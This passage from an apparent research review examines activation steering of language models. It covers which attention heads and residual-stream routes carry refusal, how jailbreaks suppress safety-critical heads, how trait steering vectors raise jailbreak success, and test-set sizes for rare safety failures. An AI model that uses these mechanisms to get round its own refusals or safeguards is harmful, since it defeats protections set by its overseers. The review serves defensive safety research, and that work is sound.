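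How the refusal vector was derived hardly changed which connections it acted through. In Gemma and Llama, Cheng and colleagues also trained two refusal vectors by gradient descent. These pointed in quite different directions from the difference-in-means vector and from each other (cosines of 0.10 to 0.42), but the important connections overlapped by about 90% or more, and the set found for one vector also worked for the others. All the vectors were added at the same layer, so the test doesn't show whether a vector added elsewhere would act through the same connections.

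Because the study covers only refusal, it can't show that refusal uses more of the network than a persona does. The closest thing to a comparison is the test by Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, who steered up to 5% of the heads in three models. They reached 80% success in every case except refusal in one model. That is weak evidence for a general difference, since small sets of heads were enough for refusal in the other two models.

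### Why redirecting attention did little for refusal

As described earlier, freezing the attention weights cost refusal steering only 8.83% of its effect on average, far less than blocking the values or the MLP inputs. That average combines steering toward refusal and away from it. The table covers only steering toward refusal. It gives the share of 100 harmless requests that each model still answered, so a higher number means that blocking the route did more to stop the steering:

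| Route blocked | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 3% | 2% |
| Attention weights | 3% | 14% | 7% |
| Values, all effects of steering | 57% | 99% | 49% |
| Values, direct effect only | 35% | 89% | 19% |
| MLP inputs, direct effect only | 29% | 53% | 62% |

Freezing the values stopped the steering almost completely in Llama, but in Qwen, removing the direct effect on the MLPs weakened it more than freezing the values did. This is a reason to doubt that query steering alone would work for refusal. Attention heads may still be usable sites, because a vector added to a head's output also enters the residual stream and reaches the later MLPs.

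Query steering did work for some other traits. In Llama 3.1 8B, Torop and colleagues found that steering queries promoted corrigibility more than steering values did. The difference from refusal could be due to the method, the model or the behavior.

The difference in methods most likely explains the different results. Cheng and colleagues added a vector to the residual stream, which pushes queries and values at the same strength. Torop and colleagues steered the queries separately, at a much higher strength. A vector added to the stream may push the queries too weakly to matter. Freezing the attention weights shows that the effect of Cheng and colleagues' vector depended little on changes to those weights, but it doesn't show what a stronger push on the queries could do.

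The model may matter as well. Freezing attention had a larger negative effect in Llama than in Gemma, and query steering also worked better in Llama. But the two studies used models of different sizes, and two families are too few to establish a pattern.

A query shift may work better for some behaviors than others, because it can only change which existing tokens a head copies from. A harmless request about planting flowers contains little that would support a refusal, wherever the model attends. But a question about corrigibility describes a proposed change to the model's goals, so attending to different parts of it could change the answer.

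Two experiments would help separate these explanations. One is to steer queries toward refusal in the three models above, with a strength tuned for queries. The other is to steer the residual stream toward corrigibility while freezing the attention weights. If query steering then produces refusal, the method was the main reason for the contrast. If freezing attention weakens the steering effect much more for corrigibility than it did for refusal, the contrast also depends on the behavior.

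### A few heads as a handle and as a weak point

A small set of heads that controls refusal would be a convenient place to intervene but also a single point of failure. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that refusal in four chat models relied heavily on a limited set of heads, mostly in the middle and upper layers, and that disabling those heads seriously weakened it. In Llama 2, largely the same heads ranked highest across 50 harmful prompts. Successful jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusal, reduced the combined contribution of the top heads.

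This is consistent with the finding that refusal steering used thousands of connections in the larger models, because a few heads can be necessary while many other components help turn their output into a refusal. The list of important heads also depends on how researchers look for them. Earlier work by Zhou and colleagues placed the safety-critical heads mainly in the early layers.

Huang and colleagues then tried to spread refusal over more heads. They trained each model further on refusals of harmful requests while switching off a random half of the heads at each step, so that the model couldn't rely on any particular few. They also trained on ordinary requests with all heads active, to preserve the model's other abilities. The table gives the range of harmful responses under four attacks, along with the rate of needless refusals on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones:

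| Model | Harmful responses, before | Harmful responses, after | Needless refusals, before | Needless refusals, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 38–100% | 0–0.7% | 79.1% | 81.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74–100% | 0–1.3% | 62.6% | 60.2% |
| Qwen 7B | 81–100% | 0–2% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| Qwen2 7B | 75–100% | 0.7–21% | 14.5% | 13.3% |

After the training, refusal was much more robust, needless refusals barely changed, and disabling heads weakened refusal more gradually. But the main comparison is with the original models, which had no additional safety training, so some of the improvement may come from the extra examples of refusal rather than the switched-off heads. A control trained on the same examples with all heads active would show how much.

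The risk of steering through a few heads depends on the kind of intervention. Suppose a head normally contributes 10 toward refusal, and a jailbreak lowers this to 1. Multiplying the head's output by 1.5 adds 5 on a normal prompt but only 0.5 on the jailbreak, so the intervention fails where it is most needed. Adding a constant vector worth 5 contributes the same amount on both prompts because it doesn't depend on the head's output. Later components could still counteract the vector, but the attack can't remove it by suppressing the head.

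### Prompts written to defeat a safeguard

Tests on ordinary harmful requests can miss most of the damage that steering does to refusal. Goyal and Daumé III (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, steered four models to stop refusing harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They tried to protect proper refusals by including harmful requests with refusals among the examples of desired behavior. The table gives their results for difference-in-means vectors, before and after steering:

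| Model | Harmless but suspicious requests answered | Safe responses to plain harmful requests | Safe responses to harmful requests with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% → 92% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84% → 94% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% → 100% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% → 81% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

Steering reduced Gemma's share of safe responses to jailbreaks by 16 points. Testing only plain harmful requests would have missed this, because steering made the model slightly safer on those. Four other steering methods also lowered resistance to jailbreaks in every model. One of them explicitly removes the part of the steering vector that overlaps with proper refusal.

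Goyal and Daumé III suggest that jailbreaks make harmful requests look harmless inside the model. In layer 20 of Qwen, the activations for harmful requests with a jailbreak lay much closer to those for harmless requests. A vector that increases compliance can then be enough to make the model comply with a disguised request. The evidence for this explanation is limited, because it comes from a two-dimensional plot of one layer in one model.

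If the explanation is right, moving a constant vector to another site wouldn't solve the problem by itself, because the vector would still push every prompt the same way. The site would matter more for an intervention that first checks whether a request is harmful. It should read the activations at a site where disguised harmful requests still look different from harmless ones, which may not be the site where it adds the vector. Goyal and Daumé III tuned the position of the intervention but didn't compare components.

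### Steering for one trait can weaken other safeguards

Steering can weaken refusal even when the target behavior is unrelated to refusal. *Steering Externalities* (2026) found that a vector for producing JSON output made models refuse fewer harmful requests, though its effect was smaller than that of a vector for general compliance. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found broader damage. Vectors computed by subtracting a base model's activations from those of a fine-tuned version made models misbehave on unrelated tasks, and the study tested this effect across model families, sizes and layers.

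*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski et al., 2026) tested residual-stream vectors for traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness in six models with up to 32 billion parameters. Depending on the trait, steering raised the success rate of simple jailbreaks by as much as 57 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 50. In the Qwen models, a self-awareness vector also made needless refusals rarer, while a vector for opposing LGBTQ rights made them much more common.

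The vector's effect on jailbreaks closely followed its overlap with the refusal direction. For one type of attack, overlap accounted for 85% to 91% of the variation between vectors in the five larger models, but almost none in the smallest. Removing the overlapping part reduced the effect by only about 15% to 25% in the five larger models, so overlap is better for predicting the effect than for explaining it. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on several directions, and that later layers can recreate the part they removed.

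Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, searched for a better direction to remove. Their method trains a direction r of length one and subtracts it from the steering vector:

v* = v − (v · r) r

Training chooses r to restore refusal of harmful requests, with two limits. The new vector has to preserve the original steering effect, and it must not increase refusal of harmless requests. The researchers tested vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness under seven conditions: plain harmful requests, three attacks also used in training and three new ones. The table gives the average share of harmful requests that succeeded, with the worst case in parentheses:

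| Vector | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% (43.5%) | 9.0% (20.6%) | 1.5% (4.7%) |
| Original | 35.0% (63.5%) | 26.8% (59.5%) | 12.5% (51.2%) |
| Standard refusal direction removed | 33.6% (61.4%) | 18.8% (35.9%) | 10.8% (51.4%) |
| Trained direction removed | 15.7% (29.5%) | 7.5% (20.3%) | 2.3% (8.3%) |

The averages understate the worst case. In Llama, the original vectors raised the average attack success rate by 11 points, but one combination of trait and attack succeeded more than half the time. In the Qwen models, steering at a strength of 1 again had little effect on plain requests, raising their success rate by only 0.6 points in the 7B model and 1.4 in the 14B model. The success rate of the most affected attack rose by 24 and 37 points, respectively.

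Subtracting the vectors isn't always safe either. In Llama, it made several attacks more successful, so a developer who subtracts a power-seeking vector to make a model safer also needs to check whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

On average, removing the trained direction preserved 88% of the intended effect in the larger Qwen model and left the effect slightly stronger than the original in the other two models. The limit on needless refusals was essential. For the corrigibility vector in Llama, the full method left the rate of needless refusals 1.8 points below the unsteered model's rate. Without that limit, the rate was 13.2 points above the unsteered model's, and without either limit, it was 50.4 points above.

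Li and Kasneci intervened only in the residual stream, as did Li and colleagues, who name attention heads as a next step. Steering attention heads can weaken refusal in the same way, because it usually amounts to adding a projected vector to the residual stream, and that vector may contain the harmful component.

Suppose the first number in the stream tracks humor and the second tracks refusal. A stream vector of (3, −2) and a projected head vector of (3, −0.5) raise humor equally, but the stream vector lowers refusal four times as much. The head vector could just as easily be the one that lowers refusal more, particularly if the selected heads support refusal. A researcher can compute how much each vector overlaps with the refusal direction before steering, but should still test with jailbreaks, since removing the standard refusal direction fixed so little.

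Query steering needs a separate test because it doesn't add a fixed vector to the residual stream. Luo and colleagues found that it could make a model overlook facts in its prompt. A model might overlook a safety rule in the same way, so the test should include rules in the system prompt.

### When the stream beat selected heads

The main exceptions to the success of head steering involved harmful traits. When Izawa and colleagues added evil, sycophancy or hallucination to Llama 3.1 8B, steering the residual stream after attention gave a better Pareto score than steering the three selected heads. For hallucination, the score was 56.3 with the residual stream and 38.5 with the heads.

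Two of the three exceptions disappear in the paper's more pessimistic score (for removal, higher is again better):

| Trait in Llama | Adding: stream | Adding: heads | Removing: stream | Removing: heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 4.7 | 6.1 | 54.2 | 99.8 |
| Sycophancy | 17.9 | 23.0 | 52.6 | 90.6 |
| Hallucination | 33.0 | 25.6 | 41.8 | 89.2 |

Steering heads was far better at removing all three traits, and a developer would usually want to remove them. The exceptions matter more to a researcher who adds a harmful trait on purpose, for example to test whether a monitor detects it.

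Steering the residual stream also sometimes did less damage to knowledge (MMLU) and instruction-following (IFEval) when adding harmful traits. Izawa and colleagues conclude that harmful responses involve more than style. They think these responses come from circuits that partly overlap with those for factual reasoning and instruction-following, so a few style heads can't control them cleanly.

That may be right, but the choice of heads could also explain the hallucination result. In Llama, the researchers used the same three heads for every trait. In Qwen, they chose a separate layer and separate heads for hallucination, and steering those heads worked better than steering any other site. Searching for hallucination heads in Llama would test this explanation.

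The evidence about knowledge and instruction-following is also less specific to harm than this account requires. The paper's main text limits the stream's advantage to harmful traits, but its figure captions extend it to adding traits in general. If the captions are right, the advantage depends more on adding a trait than on whether the trait is harmful.

### Rare failures and small test sets

If a steered model fails on a share p of prompts, the chance that n independent test prompts reveal at least one failure is

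1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model fails on one in 1,000 prompts, a test of 100 prompts has about a 10% chance of revealing the problem, while a test of 2,500 has a 92% chance. A model that passes all 100 prompts could still have a failure rate of up to about 3%.

Comparing two sites takes more data than finding a single failure. A researcher needs about 2,300 prompts per site to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 1% failure rate from a 2% rate at the usual 5% significance level. The validation sets that Torop and colleagues used, with about 100 questions each, are large enough to identify a site that often produces broken text but too small to rank sites by rare safety failures.

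Searching many sites makes the problem worse. Suppose 30 candidate settings all have a true failure rate of 3%, and a researcher tests each on 100 prompts. If the results are independent, there is a 77% chance that at least one setting shows no failures. The researcher would probably choose that setting and believe it was safer than the others. Head steering is especially prone to this error because there are so many sets of heads to try.

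A large test set can still contain too few kinds of attack. Goyal and Daumé III chose their settings on 100 validation examples without jailbreaks, then tested on 2,500 adversarial prompts. These combined 100 harmful requests with only 25 jailbreaks, so the test measures generalization to new requests better than to new kinds of attack. Li and Kasneci dealt with this by training on three attacks and including three different ones in the final test. The same split would suit a comparison of sites, with one group of attacks used to choose the site and strength and another used for the final test.

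### Deception has no site comparison yet

Izawa and colleagues, Genadi and colleagues, Torop and colleagues, and Sankaranarayanan and colleagues all compared sites, but none tested deception separately. Their closest results concern truthfulness, but a model can fail a truthfulness test because it has learned a common misconception as fact. Deception requires the model to output something that it represents internally as false. The definition of the evil persona includes deception, but the grader gives one score for the whole trait, so a high score could come from cruelty alone.

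To compare sites, a researcher could take questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to lie, give it a reason to answer falsely, then steer at each site and count how often it returns to the correct answer. The test should also include questions that the model gets wrong without any incentive to lie, because an improvement on those would suggest that steering had changed its knowledge or guessing as well as its honesty.
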